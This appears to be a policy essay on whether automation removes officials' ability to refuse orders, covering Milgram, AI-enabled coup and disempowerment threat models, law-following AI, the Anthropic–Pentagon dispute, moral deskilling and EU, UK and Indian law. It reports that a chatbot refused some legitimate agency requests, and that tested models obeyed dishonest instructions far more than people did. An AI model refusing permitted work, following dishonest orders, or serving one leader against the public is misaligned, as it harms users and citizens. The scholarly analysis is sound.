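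Later researchers have questioned what Milgram measured. Gina Perry listened to his recordings and found that the experimenter often departed from the script to put more pressure on participants. Many participants also suspected that the shocks were fake, and Perry and colleagues found in 2020 that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they wanted to help with valuable science, and point out that they usually refused when the experimenter told them they had no choice. But when Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, 70% of participants were willing to go further. Milgram's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many officials would obey a cruel order, though many probably would.

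### Officials who refused

Even in Milgram's basic experiment, 14 of the 40 men stopped obeying. Some officials have also disobeyed when far more was at stake, and they didn't always need to refuse openly.

In September 1943 Georg Ferdinand Duckwitz, a German diplomat in occupied Copenhagen, learned the date the Nazis had set for rounding up Denmark's Jews and leaked it to Danish politicians. Danes hid their neighbours and took more than 7,000 people to Sweden by boat, and the Germans deported fewer than 500.

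In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor that evening. But the departures caused such an outcry that within two weeks Nixon had agreed to hand over his secret recordings and the government had appointed a new prosecutor.

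President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building, which Yoon denied. The troops did not remove the lawmakers, who voted to end martial law within a few hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in 2025, it said the vote had been possible partly because soldiers and police had carried out their duties half-heartedly.

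These cases show that officials can frustrate an order, but not how often they do. The Australian staff who objected to Robodebt didn't stop it. But a president who expects his troops to refuse an order may never give it, leaving no refusal for historians to find. The possibility of refusal probably restrains rulers more often than the documented cases suggest, though this is very hard to measure.

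Refusal isn't always admirable either. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences because the Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Like Richardson, she was following her conscience, but couples with a legal right to marry had to wait. An official's power to refuse is most valuable as protection against the worst orders, and to keep that protection the public has to tolerate some obstruction of good ones.

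Weber had to ask civil servants to suppress their convictions because they had convictions and could act on them. An official who has obeyed for 30 years can still refuse if her minister orders something monstrous. The objection that officials were already machines is therefore only partly right.

### When an order needs fewer people

Automation could remove this check by reducing the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Suppose only one person in ten would carry out a clearly illegal order. A president who needs 10,000 of his 20,000 soldiers to seize parliament will fail, because only about 2,000 would obey. But if he needs just one engineer to send a command to a fleet of armed drones, and can replace each engineer who refuses, he has an 88% chance of finding a willing one among the first 20, assuming they decide independently. Nixon also needed only one willing person, and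 the third official he asked complied.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this reasoning to the seizure of power. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, whose reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial limit on what rulers can do. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one leader. He could present this loyalty as the ordinary obedience that weapons owe a commander-in-chief, and a military crisis could rush the decision through. He would not need to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

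Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all this required AI far more capable than the systems available then. Language models have improved greatly since, but no country has replaced its soldiers with robots.

Less dramatic abuses need much less technology. Suppose a minister wants a list of benefit claimants who have criticised the government. Twenty years ago, he would have needed dozens of clerks to read the files, and any of them could have called a journalist. A language model can read a million files overnight without any clerk learning what the minister asked for. Some technical staff would still have to give the model access to the files and could refuse, but there would be only a handful of them.

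Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower danger that requires no planned coup. They argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A government that treats its police and soldiers too badly risks a revolt, and individual officers can refuse particular orders. If AI did most of this work and produced most of the taxable wealth, governments would have less reason to serve their citizens. Citizens might still vote, but a government would risk less by ignoring them or restricting their rights.

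Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. A rentier state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to take part in politics. But it still needs human police officers. An automated state could depend on its people even less, so the comparison may understate the problem.

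But the evidence about oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over long periods, found that growing oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. This suggests that automation would be more dangerous in countries where courts and elections are already weak.

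Both arguments are predictions. History supports the premise that rulers have needed many people's cooperation and that people have sometimes withheld it. But no government has ever stopped needing that cooperation, so nobody has shown what one would do if it did.

### Machines that follow dishonest instructions

In experiments, AI models carried out dishonest instructions more often than people did. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people report die rolls and earn one cent for each point, so someone who rolls a two and reports a six gains four cents. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for an AI agent to report the rolls for them. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed the instructions. In a second version, agents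 declared income that someone else had earned, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions that called for complete dishonesty. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so newer ones might behave differently.

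The models' obedience also depended on what else the researchers told them. A flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the person's instructions, had more effect than a general reminder about fairness. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a model refuse, but it means whoever writes the instructions has a great deal of control over whether the model does.

The human figures probably overstate how often an official would refuse. The agents were strangers who gave up a few cents by being honest, whereas an official who defies her minister might lose her career. Milgram's participants had an authority standing over them, and most obeyed.

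Köbis and colleagues also found that some ways of instructing a machine made people more willing to ask for dishonesty. About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own rolls. The share fell to about 75% when they told a machine exactly what to report for each roll, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let them get a machine to cheat without telling it to. However, when people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for little or no more dishonesty from AI than from human agents.

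The dial has an equivalent in government. A minister might hesitate to tell an officer to accuse innocent people of fraud, but feel comfortable setting a system to recover as much money as possible. An officer given that vague instruction could ask what it meant, and the minister would have to state it explicitly or back down. By removing this exchange, automation could reduce the minister's moral agency as well as the officer's.

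### Software that refuses unlawful orders

If machines replace officials who might refuse an order, perhaps engineers can build machines that refuse too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that designers make AI agents that serve the people they work for but won't break important laws, such as the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They call an agent without this restriction an "AI henchman" and consider it especially dangerous in government. Under their proposal, the law could place duties directly on AI agents without treating them as persons or giving them rights.

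In one respect, a law-following system could be better than human officials at resisting illegal orders. It has no pension to lose and no family to threaten, and it won't go along with a crime just because everyone else in the office has. If a minister asked it to pick out his critics from the benefit files, it would refuse, whereas a frightened clerk might comply.

But Duckwitz broke his own state's law when he leaked the date of the round-up. A law-following AI would have kept the date secret and might have helped plan the round-up. Such an AI protects people only as well as their laws do, and a government with a large majority can change the law before it gives the order.

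It is also hard to specify what such a system should do when the law is uncertain. Forethought wants military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal, but notes that people may not trust AI with that judgement and that a leader could use AI to write persuasive legal justifications. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what is legal. South Korean soldiers could respond to such uncertainty by walking slowly, but identical software would probably reach the same conclusion in every unit at once, so one clever argument could lead an entire army to obey.

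A model can also refuse legitimate work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude in 2025. Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this.

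If engineers solved all these problems, a machine's refusal would protect the citizens on the minister's list as well as a brave clerk's would, and they might not care which had refused. But no clerk would have recognised the order as wrong and risked her job to stop it. Legislators and engineers would still exercise moral agency, because they would have decided in advance which orders a machine should refuse. Anyone who values officials' agency mainly as a protection for the public should welcome the change. Danaher, who thinks that exercising moral agency is part of a good life, would have to count it as a loss, though surely a small one compared with the harm the list might have been used to do.

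### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 an AI supplier refused the kind of demand that officials have traditionally had to accept or resist. The US military had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the California court, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked Anthropic in late 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly that it could not do so "in good conscience".

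President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose the military to dangers such as sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human supervision, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

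The government mainly argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of essential technology creates uncertainty when it reserves control over how the military uses that technology. There is also a democratic case for this view, because voters can remove a president who misuses AI but can't remove Amodei. Many people who admire Anthropic's two restrictions might feel differently about a company that refused to let its software help enforce environmental law.

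The courts disagreed about the penalty. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that Hegseth had also threatened to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. But the court said the department was free to choose another supplier.

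In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

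The dispute was about uses that the government considered lawful, so a law-following AI would have had no reason to refuse them unless a court ruled them unlawful. Anthropic's refusal was therefore closer to an official's conscientious objection than to the safeguard that O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

Anthropic's refusal was weaker than an official's in one way. A soldier who thinks an order is wrong can see what he is doing and stop, but Anthropic could not see how the department used its model and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The California court found that the restrictions in the government's version of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic therefore had to object to whole categories of use in advance and rely on the department to keep to the agreement.

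Far fewer people also had the power to refuse. When surveillance depends on thousands of analysts, each may object for different reasons, and a government can't easily replace them all. If a few companies supply the software, the decision belongs to a few executives, who also have to think about revenue. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He was in a stronger position than Nixon, who had only a few officials to turn to and had to ask them one after another under national scrutiny.

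Suppliers are less likely to refuse a government that can punish them for it. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case over the Pentagon's label, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). If Anthropic wins, companies will have more protection when they refuse, but the department will still be able to buy its AI from a company that doesn't refuse.

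## Whether moral judgement weakens when it is not used

An official can refuse an order because it is wrong only if she recognises that it is wrong. If software had decided every case in her office for ten years, she might no longer notice when she should object, even if she still had the legal right to.

A decline in moral judgement would be a different loss from having fewer occasions to use it. A caseworker gets those occasions back as soon as her department switches the software off, but if her judgement has declined in the meantime, she will handle the files worse than she used to. Danaher's argument requires only the loss of occasions, but his comparison of moral agency to an unused muscle suggests a loss of capacity too.

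The argument that people lose the capacity has four steps:

1. People become good at moral judgement by deciding real cases with real consequences.
2. Automation takes those cases away from them.
3. Their judgement therefore declines, or never develops.
4. People with worse judgement defer more to machines, and so get even less practice.

The second step is plainly true of some officials. The fourth is plausible, since someone who doubts her own judgement has good reason to follow advice. Most of the disagreement is about the first and third.

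### Mill, Tocqueville and Dewey

John Stuart Mill made this argument in 1861, in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that an absolute ruler makes good laws, appoints honest judges and taxes people fairly, much as one can imagine an AI judge that always gives the right sentence. Mill objected that even such a ruler would stunt the people's intelligence and moral capacities.

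Mill's explanation was mainly that people rarely bother to think about a question when their answer can't affect anything, so a man with no say in whether his town builds a sewer is unlikely to read about cholera. Mill accepted that people would keep some practical ability from running their families and businesses, but only within a narrow range of ideas. He even thought that a good despot did more harm than a bad one in an advanced country, because comfortable subjects lose the energy to resist the next ruler.

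Mill's remedy was to give ordinary people public duties. In the chapter *That the Ideally Best Form of Government Is Representative Government*, he praised jury service and parish offices because they make a person weigh interests other than his own and apply principles meant for the common good. He thought most jobs could not teach this, since people did them by routine and for their own benefit.

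Mill had little evidence that moral judgement weakens when it is not used. He pointed to the high quality of the speeches that Athenian orators addressed to ordinary citizens, which suggests that the audience could follow a good speech. He also ranked whole nations by how envious and passive he thought they were, but this was prejudice rather than evidence. But he also held that any real education makes people want to control their own affairs. If so, an educated population might take decisions back from machines before its abilities had declined very far.

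Alexis de Tocqueville (1835), in *Trial by Jury in the United States Considered as a Political Institution*, called the jury a free public school that is always open. Jurors learn the law from judges and lawyers, and have to attend to other people's problems. He valued civil juries most, because few people expect to face a criminal charge but anyone can be sued.

He added that he didn't know whether juries were good for the people in the lawsuit, only that they were good for the jurors. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep human decision-makers so that they can practise moral judgement. A farmer in a boundary dispute wants the right answer and never agreed to let 12 jurors practise on the case. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate, but an experienced surgeon supervises them, and future patients will need trained surgeons. A similar argument could justify having officials decide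 claims that software would decide better, but only if the practice improves their judgement.

Susienka makes a related argument about judges, doctors and citizens, separate from her claim that a defendant is owed a human decision. She takes the term "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who warned in 1937 that people lose their sense of responsibility when they feel shut out and think their contribution doesn't matter. Dewey was largely discussing schools, and argued that teachers should help set the policies they carry out. His point fits public employees well, though he was not discussing technology.

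Susienka thinks that applying a law to individuals also keeps people asking whether the law is good. In 2004, for example, the federal judge Paul Cassell had to sentence Weldon Angelos, a first-time offender who had sold marijuana while carrying a gun, to 55 years in prison. Cassell called the sentence "unjust, cruel, and even irrational" and asked the president to shorten it. Software applying the same law would have imposed the same sentence, perhaps without any official having to think about whether it was just.

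Susienka argues that people who give up responsibility for their society treat themselves as having nothing of value to contribute, which is beneath their dignity even if their abilities stay intact. She also expects delegation to weaken those abilities, but she supports this claim with Dewey's authority rather than data.

### Vallor on moral deskilling

Mill and Dewey mostly describe people who stop caring about public questions. The philosopher Shannon Vallor is more concerned with people who care but no longer know how to judge. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she borrowed the idea of deskilling from sociologists, who had used it for machinists whose expertise lost its value when factories bought automated tools. In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, Brian Patrick Green defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through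 lack of experience and practice.

The idea that moral judgement weakens when it is not used assumes that it is something like a skill. In *Virtue as a Skill*, Stichter finds this view in many ancient Greek discussions and compares a virtuous person's moral knowledge to an expert's practical knowledge. Vallor thinks skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient, because someone can see exactly what she ought to do and still not do it. But a person who wants to do right and lacks the skill will often fail.

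Vallor's examples are military, but her best argument applies to any office where people supervise machines. To be fit to overrule a decision, supervisors must be good at making decisions of that kind. They become good at it by making many of them, learning from their mistakes and getting corrections from people who already have the skill. If machines make all the decisions, future supervisors can't get this practice. Vallor doubts that textbooks or simulations could replace it, because nothing serious depends on a simulated decision.

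This means an office can lose a skill even if nobody in it gets worse. Suppose a benefits office keeps 50 former caseworkers to supervise its software, a tenth of the supervisors leave each year, and their replacements have never learned to decide claims themselves. After ten years only about 17 of the 50 supervisors will be former caseworkers, and after 20 years about six.

Vallor calls deskilling an empirical question whose answer depends on how people use a technology, and she presents no data. She also says automation isn't the only cause. Armies and welfare departments can discourage moral reasoning with checklists and decision trees.

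### Jury service and later voting

The closest thing to a test of Tocqueville's claim comes from John Gastil and colleagues, who compared court records with voting records. In a 2002 study of one county in Washington state, they found that people who served on a criminal jury that reached a verdict were more likely to vote afterwards than people whose jury deadlocked, whose trial ended early or who served only as alternates, after accounting for how often each person had voted before. The comparison is fairly good because jurors have little control over whether a defendant pleads guilty halfway through the trial.

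A larger study in 2008 covered more than 13,000 jurors in eight counties. Deliberating on a criminal jury raised turnout by a few percentage points among people who had seldom voted, and made little difference to regular voters. Civil juries had no overall effect, although Tocqueville thought they were the most educational. In 2014 Valerie Hans, Gastil and Traci Feller reanalysed the civil cases and found an increase in voting among infrequent voters if the jury had 12 members or had to be unanimous. That makes sense if serious deliberation is what increases voting, but researchers who divide up their data after finding no overall effect will sometimes find one by chance.

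These studies support Dewey more than Vallor, because voting reflects people's willingness to take part but is a poor measure of their moral capacity. Someone who has helped decide whether a defendant goes to prison may feel that her opinion counts, and so start voting. She might still vote no more wisely than before, and be no better at judging whether a neighbour deserves forgiveness. The studies also measure the effect of gaining a public duty, and the effect of losing one could be smaller or larger.

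### Skill loss after using AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced an AI detection tool. They compared examinations the doctors carried out without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those they carried out without it in the three months after.

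| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, tool switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The tool may not have caused the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% after only three months. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. The last row shows that even doctors with the tool found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, so the later patients may have had fewer of them.

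Even a clean result would be weak evidence about moral judgement. Spotting an adenoma is a perceptual skill, and a doctor who stops practising it at work has nowhere else to practise, whereas she makes moral judgements at home every day. Competent people also disagree about how much a burglar's difficult childhood should count, whereas an adenoma is either present or absent. The study is more relevant to noticing relevant details, which is one part of moral judgement. A caseworker who has grown used to software may skim past the line in a file that explains why a claimant missed her appointment.

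Research on pilots suggests that automation can weaken thinking more than manual skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognising failed instruments, and those who said their minds tended to wander while the automation was flying did worse. A supervisor who follows each case in her head might therefore keep more of her skill than one who waits for the system to flag a problem. But the sample was small, and navigation has correct answers, so the finding may not apply to moral judgement.

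Learners may be at greater risk than experts. In a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly 1,000 Turkish school pupils practised mathematics with or without an AI assistant. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice than those without AI, but scored 17% lower in an exam where neither group could use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The experiment was randomised, so it is stronger evidence than the colonoscopy study, and it suggests that offices should worry most about new recruits. Like that study, though, it didn't test moral judgement.

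Most experiments on AI and morality have measured whether advice changes people's answers while they have it, not whether their judgement weakens from disuse. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, along with advice from ChatGPT either for or against the sacrifice. The advice shifted their judgements, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but about 80% said they would have answered the same way without it. People also seem to like such advice. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*.

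These results make the fourth step more plausible, because people who admire an adviser and don't realise it is influencing them may well defer to it more over time. The results don't show that anyone's moral judgement gets worse. To test that, researchers would have to take the AI away after months of use and compare the users' moral judgement with that of people who never used it. No well-known experiment has done this. Chan asked Danaher for evidence that most people will come to rely too heavily on AI, and Vallor's claim needs evidence that such reliance does lasting damage.

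### Whether practice elsewhere is enough

People who lose moral practice at work still get plenty of it elsewhere. A woman whose files are now handled by software may still have to tell her brother that he drinks too much, or decide whether to report a colleague. The muscle comparison suggests that this practice will keep her moral judgement strong, since someone who stops lifting boxes at work can stay strong by digging her garden. The comparison supports the deskilling argument only if moral judgement is more like a set of separate muscles, one of which is used only at work.

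Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Vallor's account works only if military virtue is a special kind that people can learn only in war. Most soldiers see too little combat to form moral habits there, so they must bring those habits with them. And if only soldiers could understand military virtue, civilians would have no basis for judging what their army does.

Hovd uses an example that Vallor herself admires. On 16 March 1968, while American soldiers were murdering hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, an army helicopter pilot named Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing civilians. Thompson had been a Boy Scout and active in his church, and his family had denounced racism in segregated Georgia. Hovd thinks this upbringing prepared him to intervene at least as well as his military experience did.

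One man's biography can't settle the matter, because many of the soldiers who did the killing presumably had families and churches too. But Hovd is right that people develop basic moral concern outside work. The knowledge officials gain only at work is narrower, such as that people with depression often miss deadlines, or that a claimant who shouts may be frightened. Raising children doesn't teach this, and without it a kind person can make cruel decisions.

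Hovd expects a different kind of deskilling, in which the institution changes but the person's skill stays the same. American college basketball banned dunking from 1967 to 1976, so a player who was brilliant at it lost the benefit of his skill without getting any worse. Similarly, a caseworker could judge as well as ever in an office that no longer holds meetings about hard cases or lets her correct a decision. In this report's terms, she has lost an opportunity but kept her capacity, and her managers could restore the opportunity by changing the rules.

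Public offices were probably also poor places to learn moral judgement. Vallor says that skill needs feedback, but an official who refuses a claim rarely finds out whether the claimant was honest. The bail judges who predicted better than an algorithm had about as much experience as the colleagues who predicted worse. Prediction is only part of judging well, but if the job taught judges much, the more experienced ones would probably predict better. In a 2003 study of 92 medical students in Quebec, Johane Patenaude and colleagues found that average scores for moral reasoning fell between the start of the first year and the end of the third, at an age when students usually improve. The study suggests that professional training can fail to develop moral reasoning, at least as such tests measure it.

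Routine can weaken moral judgement. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, quotes the writer G. K. Chesterton, who thought the horrible thing about judges and policemen was that they had "got used to it" and saw only the usual man in the usual place. Zacka's indifferent officials had developed the same fault without software. Another 30 years of files would give such officials more practice in overlooking what is different about each case. A caseworker who handed the simple claims to a machine and spent an hour on each difficult one might recover some of the judgement lost to routine.

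Delacroix shares Vallor's fear that people will lose the ability to question their own practices, but she thinks software could also help prevent this. She proposes that systems for doctors and lawyers regularly ask users for their own view and sometimes interrupt them, for instance by showing a short film from the standpoint of someone their decisions affect. Vallor similarly suggests using AI to show soldiers how their decisions compare with the standards they should meet. A benefits office could try this cheaply by having the software hide its recommendation in one case out of 20 until the caseworker had written down her own. The Turkish experiment gives some reason to think such details matter. But a department that buys software to finish files faster may not want it to interrupt anyone, and officials might soon learn to skip the films.

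### A study that could test it

A benefits department could test whether moral judgement weakens without use by introducing decision software in randomly chosen offices first. Researchers would give staff in every office similar test files before the change, and one and three years after it, with the software switched off. In some files a rule would produce a cruel result, or an easily missed detail would excuse the claimant. The researchers would record whether each official noticed this, what reasons she gave, and whether she still acted when doing so meant extra work. Noticing is the easiest of these to score, because people who disagree about the right decision can still agree that a sick child was relevant to it.

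The study should include recruits who had only worked with the software, and also ask everyone about a problem unrelated to benefits, such as how three siblings should share the care of their father. If officials in the automated offices got worse at both kinds of problem, Danaher's comparison of moral judgement to a muscle would look apt. If they got worse only at benefits cases, office work probably teaches something that family life doesn't. If they got worse at neither, Hovd would be right to look for the damage in institutions.

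The study would have to be large. Suppose officials without the software notice the problem in 60% of test files and officials with it in 50%. If each judged one file, researchers would need almost 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if colleagues in the same office tend to judge alike. The department would also have to begin the study before it had installed the software everywhere, because afterwards there would be no offices without it to compare.

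## Laws and procedures that reserve decisions for people

A government can also reserve decisions for people by law before it knows how officials are affected when they stop making them. Such a law might protect the accuracy of a decision, the affected person's chance to contest it, the public's ability to hold someone responsible, or human judgement of the case. A law that protects one of these may do little for the others.

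### The European right

One of the earliest such laws, passed in France in 1978, prohibited judges from basing a ruling about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of his personality. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to other important decisions, such as those about credit and work. When the European Commission proposed the Directive, it worried that a computer's answer looks so objective that a human decision-maker may rely on it and abandon his own responsibility. But the Directive covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result.

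Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the Directive in 2018, kept the word "solely". It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises. When the exception is contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A national parliament can also let software decide benefit claims, provided the law authorising it contains suitable safeguards. In criminal justice, a separate 2016 directive prohibits solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

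Article 22 of the GDPR mainly protects the chance to contest a decision. A refusal by software can breach it even if the refusal is correct, and it doesn't cover refusals by officials, however careless. Germany protects human judgement more directly. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for assessment. Under this rule, an office could automate a calculation, but not the decision about whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

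The EU's Court of Justice closed part of the loophole in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). A German credit agency had given a woman a low score, and a lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies could avoid Article 22, the lender because an employee was involved and the agency because it had not refused the loan itself.

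The same reasoning could apply to a public agency whose staff nearly always follow a risk score, though the court did not say how often they would have to follow it. In a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a customer was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court said she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. This right helps people contest decisions, but it doesn't require a person to have considered them.

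In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The change will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states approve it.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

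Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires a "high-risk" system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits and those that help judges interpret facts and apply the law. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

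These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in benefits and courts.

Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it mostly protects accuracy in a broad sense. It requires that someone be able to override the system, but not that she judge each case. One supervisor monitoring 5,000 claims a day might satisfy it if she had good tools for spotting failures. The Act's preamble says that the final decision in a court must remain a "human-driven activity", but a preamble only guides how courts read the binding articles.

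### The UK's changes

Britain inherited Article 22 and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions by software alone even when none of the three European exceptions applies. They must tell people about such decisions and let them put their case, have a person intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, so a disability claim has more protection than a claim for help with rent.

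The new law also defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder to avoid the safeguards with a token signature. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. In practice, Britain now protects a person's chance to obtain human judgement after the decision if she asks for it.

In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. That official may never see a claim, so someone can be responsible for a decision even though no person judged the case.

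### India's draft rules for courts

India's Supreme Court has proposed much stronger protection for human judgement. Its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* would give judges exclusive authority over questions of law, fact and justice. Courts could not base a judgment or finding of fact on AI output alone. An AI system could propose a sentence, but a judge would have to evaluate the case independently. The draft would also ban risk scores for bail, reoffending and the credibility of witnesses, even as advice, so Indian judges could not use scores like those given to judges in Wisconsin and Virginia.

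These rules are not yet in force. The court published them in June 2026 and accepted comments until 15 July. A late-November report in the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft. If they are adopted, each High Court's chief justice would choose when they take effect there.

The draft also would not let an official excuse a plainly wrong decision by saying that the system was opaque or had invented something. Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* describes a case in India in which a trial court relied on precedents that AI had fabricated. The Supreme Court said that a decision based on fake precedents would be misconduct rather than an ordinary error.

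Officials must take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but one clause could weaken these protections by letting the responsible official skip verification if she records her reasons in writing. She still couldn't let AI decide the verdict, because the ban on that is absolute. But a judge might skip checking an AI summary of 800 pages of evidence and write that the tool is usually reliable. If the summary was wrong, she could judge the case conscientiously and still rely on a false account of it.

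### When a signature is enough

The United States has no general federal right like Article 22 of the GDPR. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. A judge can usually meet that condition by saying that other factors supported the same result, and the defendant can't easily show otherwise.

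In *Phillips v. Parlade*, which a federal court in Nevada decided on 12 August 2026, T. Matthew Phillips sued Mari Parlade, the state judge in his family case, and accused her of leaving a ruling entirely to AI. She had denied five of his motions for lacking a required heading, according to Yona's *No Can Sue*. Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters, and concluded that software had read the motions and nobody had checked.

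The plaintiff's evidence that Parlade used AI was weak, because a hurried clerk could make the same mistake. A magistrate judge counted at least ten federal cases that the plaintiff had brought over alleged misconduct connected to state courts (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, *Order to Show Cause*, 2025). Berman (2026) adds in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all.

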